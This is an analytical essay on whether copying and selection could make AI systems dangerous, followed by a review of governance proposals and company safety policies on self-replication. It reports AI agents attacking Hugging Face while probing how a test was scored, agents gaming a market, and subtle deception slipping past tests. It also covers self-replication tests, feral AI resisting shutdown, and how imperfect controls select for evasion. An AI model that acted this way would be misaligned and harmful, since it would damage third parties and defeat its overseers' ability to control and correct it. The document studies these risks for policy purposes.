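The pricing experiments were closed, so researchers knew who had given each agent its instructions. It is much harder to find out who instructed the agents on Moltbook, the discussion forum for bots. Soon after the forum opened in early 2026, agents seemed to found religions, complain about their owners and propose private languages, and many readers took this as a sign of an independent AI society.

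In February 2026, the security company Wiz gained access to Moltbook's poorly protected database and found that about 17,000 people owned its 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Wiz also found that the site had no way to check whether an account belonged to an AI. People could therefore exploit easily created identities, just as agents can, by posting as bots or by registering thousands of bots to make one opinion look widely shared.

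The researcher Ning Li used the timing of posts to look for human involvement. OpenClaw agents wake at regular intervals, so they tend to post regularly unless their owners keep prompting them. Li traced six of the forum's most famous episodes to the accounts that started them and found none that clearly began with an agent acting alone. Three of the accounts had the irregular timing typical of human involvement, one was mixed, and two had posted too little to classify.

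Timing can't fully settle the question, because an owner can write a provocative system prompt once and then leave the agent to post on a schedule. Most of the forum's ordinary traffic may well be automatic, but the episodes that made Moltbook famous are weak evidence of what agents do when nobody directs them. The Hugging Face transcripts are much stronger evidence, because investigators could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it and read the reasoning behind it.

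## Whether selection would make AI systems dangerous

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no history of selection, so AI systems can do harm without it. An evolutionary argument for danger has to show that copying and competition would make harmful AI systems common, even if most began harmless and people tried to keep them that way. Biologists, philosophers and AI researchers have argued about this since 2023, mostly by analogy with animals.

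### From competition to selfishness

Hendrycks (2023) started the dispute in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* by arguing that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both premises are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, even if some developers succeed in building altruistic ones.

Hendrycks thinks AI systems will easily meet Lewontin's three conditions. Companies, armies and private users want different things from their agents, which provides variation. Heredity only requires new systems to resemble earlier ones, and even models trained from scratch do, because developers reuse designs and data that worked before. People also copy some systems more than others. In his example, Microsoft gave its Internet Explorer browser large advantages, but users left it for Chrome, and Microsoft's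 next browser uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

Wheat meets these conditions too, so the first premise also needs competition strong enough to override what people want. In Hendrycks's account, a company at first checks its agent's work carefully. After the agent goes months without a mistake, the company stops checking because checks cost money. Later it gives the agent vague goals, a bank account and authority over other agents. Companies that hold back lose business to those that don't. Hendrycks accepts that global coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent this.

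The second premise depends on what "selfish" means. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads a system's own information, often to the detriment of others, whatever the system intends. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner, so a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear. The equivalent for AI is two agents with slightly different instructions, one not to break the law and the other not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has all the first one's options plus some profitable illegal ones, so customers who look only at results would tend to copy it.

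Selection can also favour helping others through kinship or repeated dealings. Hendrycks doubts that these mechanisms would protect people from advanced AI. Repeated dealings give an agent a reason to treat people well only while people have something it needs, and he expects AI systems to depend on people less and less.

His definition of selfishness makes the argument look stronger than it is. He says that an AI system that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. Spreadsheet software would also count as selfish by that standard, so it follows almost automatically that successful AI systems will be selfish. The frightening conclusion, which concerns systems that deceive people, gather power and resist shutdown, needs a separate argument.

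### Dogs, cats and language models

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks changes his definition of natural selection partway through his argument. He uses Lewontin's minimal conditions to show that AI will evolve by natural selection, and those conditions also cover every kind of breeding. But his evidence that selection produces selfishness comes from wild animals, which nobody breeds. Dogs meet the same conditions, and people have made many breeds meek and obedient, largely by killing aggressive dogs or not letting them breed.

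Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats qualify only partly, since most choose their own mates. According to Boudry and Friederich, today's AI systems qualify easily, because people decide what to build, test and release, and they mostly want something useful and obedient. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

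This kind of selection can cause other harms. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees that the selection of AI would not create a wish to dominate, because developers and users select systems for pleasing people. But it also describes users who became paranoid or psychotic, or killed themselves, after chatbots encouraged their thinking.

Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. In a milder case, the arithmetic market described earlier, researchers controlled every copy, yet the token market ended up full of agents that charged for worthless answers. Those agents weren't selfish in any alarming sense, so selfishness is a poor guide to how much damage selection can do.

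The paper also argues that AI evolution is less Darwinian than animal evolution because developers share improvements across lineages, so the lineages mix and selection "loses traction". This part is less convincing, since bacteria evolve faster by swapping genes for antibiotic resistance. Sharing does change what selection acts on. If people copy a line of a system prompt from agent to agent, the line can become common whether or not the agents carrying it do well.

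### Competition in aviation and nuclear power

Boudry and Friederich also dispute that competition erodes safety. Flying became much safer while airlines competed fiercely, because passengers care about safety, investigators publish what went wrong, and regulators set standards. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although early critics had predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would make it more dangerous.

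These cases show that competition does not always make technology unsafe. They are less reassuring about AI agents, because an airline's customers are exposed to the danger of a crash, while AI agents can harm people who are not their customers, as when agents attacked Hugging Face. In the earlier example of the ten-cent safety check, the careful agent survived only where buyers could recognise it and bore the losses themselves.

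The philosophers Boudry and Friederich acknowledge other differences between reactors and AI systems. A reactor can fail in a limited number of well-understood ways, whereas a general-purpose AI system can cause harm in ways no regulator has listed. Engineers also understand reactors far better than they understand the inside of a language model. They reply that a system with many uses will face many kinds of testing, and that breeders succeeded for thousands of years without knowing what a gene was. They admit that breeding without this knowledge sometimes went wrong, such as when new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous.

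### Breeding for intelligence

In their April 2026 paper on evolvable AI, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say they think the comparison with farm animals fails for another reason. Farmers select for milk, fur colour or the size of a corn stalk, none of which helps an animal or plant escape. AI developers select for cognitive capacity, which they describe as "closing the very gap that enables human control". Their argument therefore applies even while people control reproduction. Once people lose that control, selection favours whatever spreads. They cite Tierra, where parasites and cheats evolved without anyone selecting for them.

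In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry offers chess programs as a counterexample. Programmers have selected them for decades, and they play far better than any person, but they are no harder to switch off. He thinks a desire to survive or dominate has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

Chess is a convenient example, because skill at chess is useless for getting out of a computer. Developers now select agents for writing code, finding security holes and working for hours without help, which are the skills that replication requires. On ability, the three biologists and AI researchers have the better case. (Claude became far better at Palisade's replication test in under a year, and nobody was breeding it to replicate.)

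A common argument outside evolutionary theory is that almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to stay running, since it can't achieve the goal if someone switches it off. *Instrumental succession* objects that this assumes the system already has a fixed goal or some interest in survival, and that no one has identified a clear mechanism that would produce such drives. It explains apparent self-preservation in today's models as imitation of human behaviour in their training data. That may be right, but an agent can do harm without a lasting drive, as the Hugging Face attackers did when they were mostly trying to find out how a test was scored.

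The two camps also disagree about what counts as breeding. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think selection among open-weight models looks more like ecology than farming, because anyone can copy and modify the models, so thousands of users, hobbyists and competitors all shape which versions spread. A company may select for docility, then a social media platform for engagement and criminals for skill at attack. Boudry replies that dogs and medieval crops also came from thousands of separate breeders, and that the breeders' varied aims make AI systems less likely to all converge on one selfish type. If criminals breed a harmful system, he blames the criminals rather than blind evolution.

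His history is accurate, but nobody can end the lineage of a flawed open-weight model the way medieval breeders could stop breeding from a vicious dog.

### How much control is enough

Control over reproduction is usually partial, so it helps to put a number on it. Suppose a harmful trait would give an agent 1 + *s* times as many copies as an honest agent if nobody interfered, and that people detect and delete a share *d* of the harmful agents before they reproduce. The trait spreads if

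(1 + s) × (1 − d) > 1, which means d < s / (1 + s)

If cheating gives an AI system 20 per cent more copies, people have to catch more than one cheat in six for cheating to die out. If cheating doubles the number of copies, they have to catch more than half.

Much of the dispute is about these two quantities, which nobody has measured in a real market. Hendrycks expects *s* to be large and competition to push *d* down, because checking is expensive. Boudry and Friederich expect customers and regulators to punish bad behaviour, which would keep *d* high and could make *s* negative. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect *d* to fall as systems become more capable. All of them agree that it is dangerous if nobody controls reproduction. In that case, *d* is zero unless someone hunts down the copies, so even a tiny advantage lets the trait spread.

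*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) adds the possibility that selection favours a mixture of agents that serve people and agents that look after themselves. It extends a model by Brennan and Lo in which the lineage with the highest long-run compound growth in a risky environment wins. In an invented example, agents that serve people leave 3 copies each in good years and 0.5 in bad years, when their customers run out of money. Agents that look after themselves do the reverse. If good and bad years alternate, a lineage with only one type grows 1.5-fold every two years (3 × 0.5). A lineage that always has half of each type averages 1.75 copies per agent every year, so it grows about threefold every two years (1.75 × 1.75).

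In that model, mutual benefit is therefore not enough to make AI systems fully aligned with people. The paper also finds a minimum "targeting accuracy", below which selection favours no alignment at all. This presumably measures how reliably people's support goes to the systems that help them. If so, it plays a similar role to *d*, since people need to tell helpful systems from harmful ones in order to reward them.

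### Deception and rare failures

A system that understood which traits its breeders wanted could pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish system would do this, but they point out that it would already have to be selfish, so the argument assumes what it is supposed to prove. For evolution to produce such a system, deception would have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it. In practice, Boudry says, AI companies retrain their models when they find this kind of behaviour.

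Retraining only works on deception that someone finds. Suppose cheating again brings 20 per cent more copies, but people catch half of the clumsy cheats and only a tenth of the subtle ones. On average, an honest agent then leaves 1 copy, a clumsy cheat 0.6 and a subtle cheat 1.08. The clumsy cheats soon disappear, which looks like progress, but the subtle ones grow from one in a thousand to about as many as the honest agents in 90 generations. Ninety generations would take decades if each were a new flagship model, but only three months for system prompts that a company revises every day.

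None of this requires a motive. The 32-byte programs that evolved to halt early during tests had no concept of a test. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) models the same problem in populations of "beliefs", each with a score on an alignment test and a separate value for its real effect. In the model, repeated testing and selection can spread deceptive beliefs to the entire population. A simulation can show only that this is possible, and how likely it is depends on how closely test scores follow real effects.

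In biology, successful deception helps more copies of the deceiver's genes survive. Boudry makes a deeper objection to talk of deception in *What Does AI Want?*, arguing that a deployed language model has no such stake because its future spread doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. This is true of a chatbot that invents a reference, but less clearly true of a sales agent that a company will copy to a hundred branches if it sells well. In the experiment by El and Zou, real people preferred the pitches of a model trained on what had won over audiences, so a persuasive falsehood could affect how many copies of such an agent a company makes.

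Boudry made a shorter version of his case in "Domesticated, not feral", a July 2026 letter to the journal. In their published reply, Müller and colleagues mainly argue that as AI systems become more complex, evaluators will have to judge them "phenotypically", by their behaviour rather than their inner workings, and that tests of behaviour can easily miss rare catastrophic failures.

A system can pass many tests and still fail often once it is widely copied. If a system fails in a share *p* of tasks, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A system that fails on average three times in 10,000 tasks therefore has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 10,000 tests without a single failure. If its copies then do ten million tasks a day, they will fail about 3,000 times a day. Testers could look for failures deliberately instead of sampling tasks at random, but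 this would help only with failures they have thought of.

Boudry answers that dog breeders have always worked this way. But a breeder who misjudges a dog gets one bad litter, and can watch the puppies grow up before breeding from them. With AI, a company may be running millions of copies of a misjudged model within a day, all with the same fault.

### Precaution

Müller and colleagues argue for precaution because nobody can settle these questions yet. They quote the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They conclude that when informed opinion includes the possible collapse of human society, the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

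Boudry thinks precautionary reasoning has a bad record because it ignores the harm of doing without a technology. He blames it for delays to genetically modified rice that could have prevented blindness, and for the suspension of a Covid vaccine over blood clots that the disease caused far more often. But he also mentions a narrower rule against risking catastrophic and irreversible harm, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein allows for.

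The Rio text is milder than the conclusion Müller and colleagues draw from it. It covers only "cost-effective" measures, so someone still has to weigh costs against benefits. That isn't difficult in the most dangerous case, and Boudry supports Müller and colleagues' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. The principle would matter more for restrictions on open-weight models, which have many legitimate users.

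### If AI systems went feral

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept a conditional version of Hendrycks's conclusion. They argue that AI systems would probably come to resist being switched off and pose a grave danger if the systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power and money over many generations. They describe such AI as having "gone feral", like animals that escape from human control and breed on their own.

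They disagree with the biologists about how near this is. In his letter, Boudry calls the PNAS paper's assessment "overstated", and Müller and colleagues cite the replication experiments in reply. But despite his letter's reassuring title, Boudry finds it plausible in his longer essay that self-replicating systems are "bound to" get loose eventually, by accident or because someone releases them.

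He expects the result to resemble the long struggle between computer viruses and antivirus software, with neither side winning for good. He argues that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and that well-behaved AI systems would help to hunt the feral ones. In a footnote he mentions an exception, that early humans drove many large animals to extinction, but he discounts it because those animals had no intelligent allies. But parasites usually spare their hosts because they need them, and AI systems would need people only as long as they depended on them for electricity, hardware and money.

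A reader commenting on the essay distinguished wild animals, such as wolves, from feral ones, such as stray dogs, which still wag their tails because their ancestors were pets. AI systems could only be feral, so the first escaped generations would inherit whatever good behaviour their developers had trained into them. How long this behaviour lasted would depend on how much it reduced the number of copies they made. If docile agents left 5 per cent fewer copies per generation than the others, they would fall from 99 per cent of the population to half in about 90 generations. Someone could also retrain an open-weight model to be more aggressive before releasing it.

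Boudry and Friederich also doubt that selection would make AI systems dangerous because, they argue, highly intelligent systems would design their own successors. Their evolution would then not be blind, and Boudry and Friederich see no reason to expect a superintelligence to submit to a process as clumsy as blind evolution. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, also assumes that AI systems would strongly direct the design of their descendants, but he still treats the result as evolution because some systems would be more successful than others at designing and propagating descendants. Foresight would let a single system choose its future, but competing designers would face the same problem as competing companies, since one that made its successors less inclined to spread could lose out to one that didn't.

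### Major transitions

The full title of the PNAS paper warns of "a new major transition in evolution". John Maynard Smith and Szathmáry introduced the idea of major transitions in the 1990s to describe a few changes that altered how evolution works. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* describes them as changes in inheritance and organisation that greatly affected what later lineages could evolve. For example, separate replicating molecules joined into chromosomes. Linked genes were then copied together, so they gained less by competing. Later, simple cells gave rise to complex ones, and single cells to many-celled bodies. Open Forum counts seven or eight such transitions in nearly four billion years.

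Evolvable AI might be another major transition, because it would change both what evolves and what it is made of. The abstract of the PNAS paper, as reproduced by The Living Library, calls this a possible "Life 2.0". Szathmáry warns of a transition in which AI replaces or at least dominates humans, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species*. Calling the change a major transition doesn't add evidence for that outcome. Bacteria still thrive billions of years after complex cells evolved, so a major transition need not eliminate what came before.

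Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg describe a different outcome in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025). As people and AI come to depend more on each other, they might eventually function as one unit, and selection would then act on the combination. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* calls the idea speculative and compares it to the fusion of two microbes that produced the complex cell. One of those microbes became the mitochondria, which supply most of our cells with energy and can no longer live alone.

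Rainey distinguishes transitions that only change how information is stored and passed on from those that also create a new unit of selection at a higher level. Writing may have been a transition of the first kind. The second kind is much more demanding, because the parts have to succeed or fail together, as the cells of one body do. Many people already rely on AI every day, but that doesn't tie their reproduction to a model's.

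His earlier suggestion of AI devices that parents pass to their children shows what such a tie would require. Suppose each family has two children on average, and each child gets a copy of the family's assistant. If an assistant exploits its family, and the family raises only 1.5 children as a result, the assistant leaves 1.5 copies instead of 2, and selection works against it. But if exploiting the family also earns enough to place one extra copy with strangers, the harmful assistant leaves 2.5 copies and spreads.

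Today nearly all copies of AI systems spread in that second way, from companies to strangers rather than from parent to child. Selection also acts much faster on models than on families. If a human generation lasts 25 years and developers release a new model every six months, models go through 50 rounds of selection for every one among families. A true merger would need AI systems that reproduce only along with people and about as slowly, and no developer has a commercial reason to build such systems.

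## Rules on copying and lineage

Boudry and the biologists he criticises agree that AI evolution becomes dangerous when nobody controls reproduction, so the obvious remedy is to control it. *Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, makes this its main recommendation. Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, summarises the recommendation as saying that the reproduction of AI systems must stay under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete".

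### Central control of reproduction

The paper applies this to each ingredient of evolution, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*. An AI system would need a person's approval to deploy or host itself. Reviewers would check where adapters and merged models came from, which would limit what passes to the next generation. Routine tests would penalise deception so that selection stopped favouring it. The paper also calls for licences, staged releases, audits and ways for people to override a system.

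*Robot Evolution*, a 2021 paper on physical robots that evolve, proposed a similar control. All robots would reproduce at one centre, where people could count them, test each new one and shut the process down. This suits robots because making one takes parts and a workshop, but a new software agent needs only a computer, so there is no single place to guard.

The three scientists want complete control because any imperfect control selects most strongly for traits that help a system escape it. Bacteria evolved resistance to antibiotics in this way. Tighter control selects more strongly for evasion, as long as some attempts still succeed. If a barrier blocks 99 of every 100 unauthorised attempts at copying, a variant that gets through twice in 100 attempts instead of once leaves twice as many copies. If the barrier blocks only 10 in 100, a variant that gets through 91 times instead of 90 leaves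 only about 1 per cent more.

Limiting replication also leaves fewer copies in which evasion could arise. If each escaped copy leaves *R* copies on average, and *R* is below 1, one escape produces an average of *R*/(1 − *R*) descendants before the line dies out. That is nine descendants if *R* is 0.9 and one if *R* is 0.5. Suppose one new copy in 1,000 has a change that defeats the controls. A thousand separate escapes would then produce about nine such variants if *R* is 0.9 and about one if *R* is 0.5. Imperfect control can therefore achieve a great deal, especially if escapes are rare. Complete control may be out of reach, though. Boudry notes in Quillette that after centuries of effort, people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox.

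The proposal also needs to define reproduction, because cloud software starts extra copies of a chatbot whenever demand rises. If a central authority had to approve each copy, the service would stop working at busy times. If a standing permission held by the company counts as approval, the company controls reproduction instead of the central authority. No authority today could run such a system across all countries.

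Müller and colleagues, in their reply to Boudry, compare the situation to the years before Covid-19, when scientists already knew the routes by which new diseases pass from animals to people, and stricter regulation could have constrained them. This is a good reason to regulate early, but regulators would still need to know which systems to regulate.

### The evolvability risk assessment

In a July 2026 letter, Rana and Singh of the Indian Council of Medical Research argue that current rules, including the EU's AI Act and the risk-management framework of the US standards agency NIST, focus mainly on a model's capabilities and intended use. Such rules, they argue, could miss the point at which a single system becomes a population of agents that persist and can change. They would therefore add an "evolvability risk assessment" of whether a system could become a lineage.

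The assessment covers five properties. Two examples help show how well these properties separate routine software from dangerous software. The first is a hypothetical furniture shop with 200 sales agents that run on a rented model. Every night, the shop's software deletes the 20 least profitable prompts, has the model rewrite the 20 most profitable, and starts 20 new agents with the results. The second is a program that copies itself, unchanged, onto hijacked TV boxes.

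| Property | What counts | Furniture shop | Unchanging replicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | Copying itself or starting new instances without a person | Yes, every night | Yes |
| Lasting heritable parts | Prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code or policies | Yes, prompts | Yes, everything |
| Variation | Rewriting, fine-tuning, merging, making tools, self-modification | Yes, rewriting | No |
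| Selection pressure | Rewards, benchmarks, engagement, market performance, survival, evasion | Yes, profit | Yes, but the copies are identical |
| Access to the environment | Browsers, command lines, cloud services, robots, an institution's workflows | Yes, email and orders | Yes |

The shop has all five properties and the replicator has only four, although the replicator is clearly more dangerous. The properties are a fairly good test of whether something can evolve, but not of how dangerous it is.

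Rana and Singh do not treat the five properties as a verdict. They want developers of "high-impact" agentic systems to keep lineage records, and they would tie the decision to release a system to six requirements:

- The system can't acquire cloud computing autonomously.
- It can't deploy itself without supervision.
- Every variant of an agent carries a digital signature, and someone can revoke it.
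- Agents run in a sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach.
- Somebody independent logs risky uses of tools.
- The developer fixes shutdown tests in advance, to check that the system still accepts correction in conditions unlike those of its training.

These requirements separate the two cases better. Nobody can revoke the replicator, which deploys itself, whereas the shop's owner can end every lineage by closing one account with the model provider. But the shop also breaks the second requirement if nobody reads the new prompts before they go live. At ten minutes per prompt, reading them would take an employee three hours and twenty minutes a day. A company with 2,000 new prompts a night would need 333 hours, so it would have to rely on automatic checks, and Rana and Singh don't explain whether those count as supervision. It is also unclear whether the shop's software acquires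 cloud computing "autonomously" when it rents an extra server before Christmas.

The shop still poses a risk. In Pilgrim's token market, the same procedure produced agents that charged for worthless answers, and the shop's most profitable prompts could be ones that lead agents to promise impossible delivery dates. Refunds and complaints should therefore count against a prompt's score. A sandbox wouldn't prevent this harm, because the agents cause it while doing their jobs. An assessment should distinguish between harm inside a system that the owner can stop and spread beyond the owner's reach, because they need different remedies.

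The letter also gives no numbers, although its title includes the phrase "operational risk thresholds", and it doesn't define "high-impact". A usable standard would need to specify at least how many copies one instruction can stop, the time between generations, and the share of new variants that a person or a reliable test checks.

### Lineage records

Rana and Singh want the records to cover system prompts, memory states, tool libraries, adapters, model merges, reward models (the models that score outputs during training) and deployment settings. The furniture shop's records could list each prompt's parent, what changed, the date and how many agents used it. Twenty new prompts a night add up to 7,300 a year, which would take up only 365 megabytes even at 50 kilobytes each.

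If one prompt turns out to produce false promises about delivery dates, the shop can use the lineage record to find and remove every prompt descended from it. The record would also give researchers the family tree they need to distinguish selection from chance, and few other measures would provide as much evidence with so little effort.

Lineage records are most useful when they are complete. If each new variant has a 5 per cent chance of its parent going unrecorded, only about 60 per cent of variants have an unbroken record after ten generations, and 36 per cent after twenty. Within one company, software can write every entry automatically. On public model-sharing sites, uploaders usually name the parent model themselves, and can leave it out to hide a model's origin. Merged models have several parents, so one missing entry can break several lines of descent.

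A digital signature shows who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is safe. Revoking the signature works only if the machine running the agent checks it and refuses to run revoked agents. Companies could build this check into their own servers, but whoever controls a machine can remove it.

### Digital proto-life

In a 2026 article in *AI and Ethics*, Karl Ulrich of the University of Pennsylvania also proposes governing evolution instead of trying to give AI systems the right goals. He argues that software already provides replication, variation and differences in fitness, through cloud platforms, shared open-source code and cryptocurrency incentives. The article explores what might follow from this "digital proto-life" in three stories, which are scenarios and not forecasts.

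In "Lamarck", coding agents modify themselves, as the Darwin Gödel Machine already does under supervision. "Remora" is about companion chatbots that seek resources and form emotional bonds with users. The iLands agents that emailed strangers for money are a crude version of these. "Mycelium" is about trading bots inside a "DAO-LLC", a limited liability company (LLC) run as a DAO, which is an organisation that runs on blockchain code and its members' votes. This legal form lets a bot's organisation own property and sign contracts. Wyoming has allowed such companies since 2021, so that part of the story needs no new law.

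None of these systems needs general intelligence to build up a computing budget or legal influence. Ulrich proposes four instruments.

The first rule is a limit on replication rates, modelled on R0, which epidemiologists define as the average number of people each case infects at the start of an outbreak, before anyone is immune or has responded. A limit of 1 makes sense for unauthorised copies but not for all copies, since any product gaining customers would exceed it.

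Regulators would also have trouble measuring *R*. Suppose monitors find 400 copies one week and 520 the next, growth of about 3.7 per cent a day. If copies last 10 days on average, *R* is about 1.4, and if they last 40 days, it is about 2.5. Monitors can tell that *R* is above 1 without knowing how long copies last, but only if they find the same share of copies each week. If the number of copies stayed at 1,000 but the share that monitors found rose from 40 to 52 per cent, they would report the same growth. A limit on *R* would work better as a test before release, when a developer can count every copy, although developers could learn little from a test environment about how quickly outsiders would remove copies.

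The second instrument is a public registry of vulnerabilities in self-modifying code. In existing registries for ordinary software, each entry names the affected versions. A self-modifying agent may have a new version within a day, so an entry would have to name a lineage instead. Ulrich's registry would therefore depend on something like Rana and Singh's records.

The third, digital biosafety levels, borrows from laboratories, which handle ordinary yeast on an open bench and the Ebola virus in sealed suits. An agent that can change its own prompt might need only a log, while one that can copy itself might have to stay on an isolated network. Sorting agents into levels would be difficult for the same reason as in the furniture shop example, because the same abilities can be routine in one setting and dangerous in another.

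The last instrument is the adaptive regulatory sandbox, in which a company tries out a product under a regulator's supervision and the regulator adjusts the rules as results come in. This is different from the sandbox that confines an agent. A regulatory sandbox could produce the measurements that the other three instruments need, but it would attract companies that want to cooperate and would reveal little about people who release agents anonymously.

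### What binding law covers

No government has adopted Ulrich's limit, but some laws already touch on self-replication. In the EU's AI Act, one of the recitals (the explanatory passages before the articles) lists models that make copies of themselves among the possible risks. Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year* claims that the Act does not specifically address self-replication, which is nearly right if one counts only the articles that impose duties.

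The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, names self-replication as one possible source of "loss of control". Loss of control is one of four risks that companies must assess for their most powerful models. If a model copies its own weights out of the company's systems, the company must report it within five days. But companies set their own levels of acceptable risk, so the code does not ban models that can replicate.

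Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still meet the underlying duties in the Act. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show by other means that it complies. The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, has no clause on self-replication. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. Loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury, so a model that copied itself onto a thousand servers without hurting anyone would not qualify on that ground. It might still qualify if the model deceived its developer to get around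 the developer's controls, and the deception showed that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, is similar but shortens the deadline to 72 hours.

California's attorney general can also seek penalties of up to $1 million if a large developer breaks its own published framework. This makes voluntary promises partly enforceable. It also gives companies a reason to promise less, since they write the frameworks and can change them if they publish and explain the change.

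OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, uses the terms of these laws in its sections on loss of control, critical safety incidents and reporting to outside bodies. Self-replication may therefore matter more to companies as a possible incident than as an ability they test for.

These laws contain almost nothing about heredity. The EU code comes closest, with a form where developers list the models their own model is based on. But under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Fine-tuning a model on 100 million tokens, after its developer trained it on 30 trillion, uses about 1/300,000 of the original computing. Changing a system prompt involves no training, so the kind of evolution in Pilgrim's market would not appear on the form.

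### Red lines that nobody can enforce

International statements are much stricter. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people signed, urged governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. Its examples of such limits include a ban on systems that can replicate themselves without explicit human authorisation.

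Neither statement is a treaty, and nobody can penalise a company for ignoring it. The wording would also cause trouble in a treaty, because it counts any human's instruction to replicate as approval, whether it comes from a criminal or from researchers, as in Palisade's experiment. A workable ban would have to require approval from the owner of every machine that receives a copy, which would allow Palisade's test and forbid the criminal's copying.

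The Beijing wording also covers self-improvement, so it could apply to Continual Harness, in which a model rewrites its own prompt while it plays Pokémon. A ban that treats copying and self-improvement alike would be hard to pass and even harder to enforce.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed

Live in the Future says both companies weakened their rules on self-replication in the same twelve months that Claude improved sharply in Palisade's test. The companies' documents support the claim that they weakened the rules, but most of the dates Live in the Future gives are wrong.

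Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, made early signs of self-replication a trigger for its third safety level, which brought stricter security and limits on deployment. In October 2024, version 2.0 replaced that trigger with a "checkpoint" for autonomous abilities. Reaching the checkpoint led to more testing but did not automatically bring in the stricter rules.

OpenAI's framework changed in a similar way. The December 2023 beta version tracked autonomy as one of its main risks, and its top level included a model that could survive and replicate in the wild with minimal human instruction. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI had promised not to release any model above "medium" risk. The next version of the *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement abilities. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*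 lists "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" among the new research categories, which cover risks that do not yet meet the criteria for tracking. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for these risks, but a result in a research category does not block a release.

Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) described this change as OpenAI adding a category for models that could self-replicate, and Fortune found experts who praised the stronger emphasis on autonomous replication. Replication did get its own heading, but a model's ability to replicate could no longer block its release. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected at the time, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, that replication belonged at the top level. By his account, OpenAI doesn't consider replication worrying enough unless someone can point to a particular harm that comes with it. He thinks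 defending only against threats one can describe in detail will fail.

Both changes came before May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the model that scored 6 per cent, so they can't have been a response to the rise that followed. Live in the Future's timeline wrongly places Anthropic's late 2024 change after May 2025. The article also claims that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed self-replication from the triggers for the third safety level in February 2026, but self-replication had stopped being an automatic trigger sixteen months earlier.

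According to Live in the Future, Version 3.0 did drop Anthropic's binding commitment to halt development if safety measures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) centres on a Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular Risk Reports, and moves the numbered safety levels to an appendix. The fairest criticism of both companies is that they did not restore an automatic trigger once models could replicate in tests.

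Replication can still trigger OpenAI's rules indirectly. A model that spreads by breaking into computers needs strong hacking skills, which the company tracks. But a model that rents servers with money it has earned might not reach any of the company's capability thresholds.

The companies mainly enforce these rules themselves. Anthropic (2026) calls its policy a "voluntary framework". Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, has been able to request outside reviews of the Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. These powers give it a check on the company, but a narrower one than the power to stop a release.

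After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, some experts thought the models might already have reached a risk category that called for temporary restrictions under OpenAI's own policy, Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models...*. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused its largest planned training run and began to prepare another version of the policy. The pause shows that a company can restrain itself even when this delays its work. But OpenAI also decided whether its rules applied, and could rewrite them afterwards.

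### Rules for models that anyone can download

Nearly all these rules depend on a company that controls the model and can keep records, revoke an agent or refuse to release a new version. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can do none of this for other people's copies. A strict reading of Rana and Singh's requirement that variants be revocable would therefore rule out open-weight agents altogether, which would be a major loss for the many people who use them legitimately.

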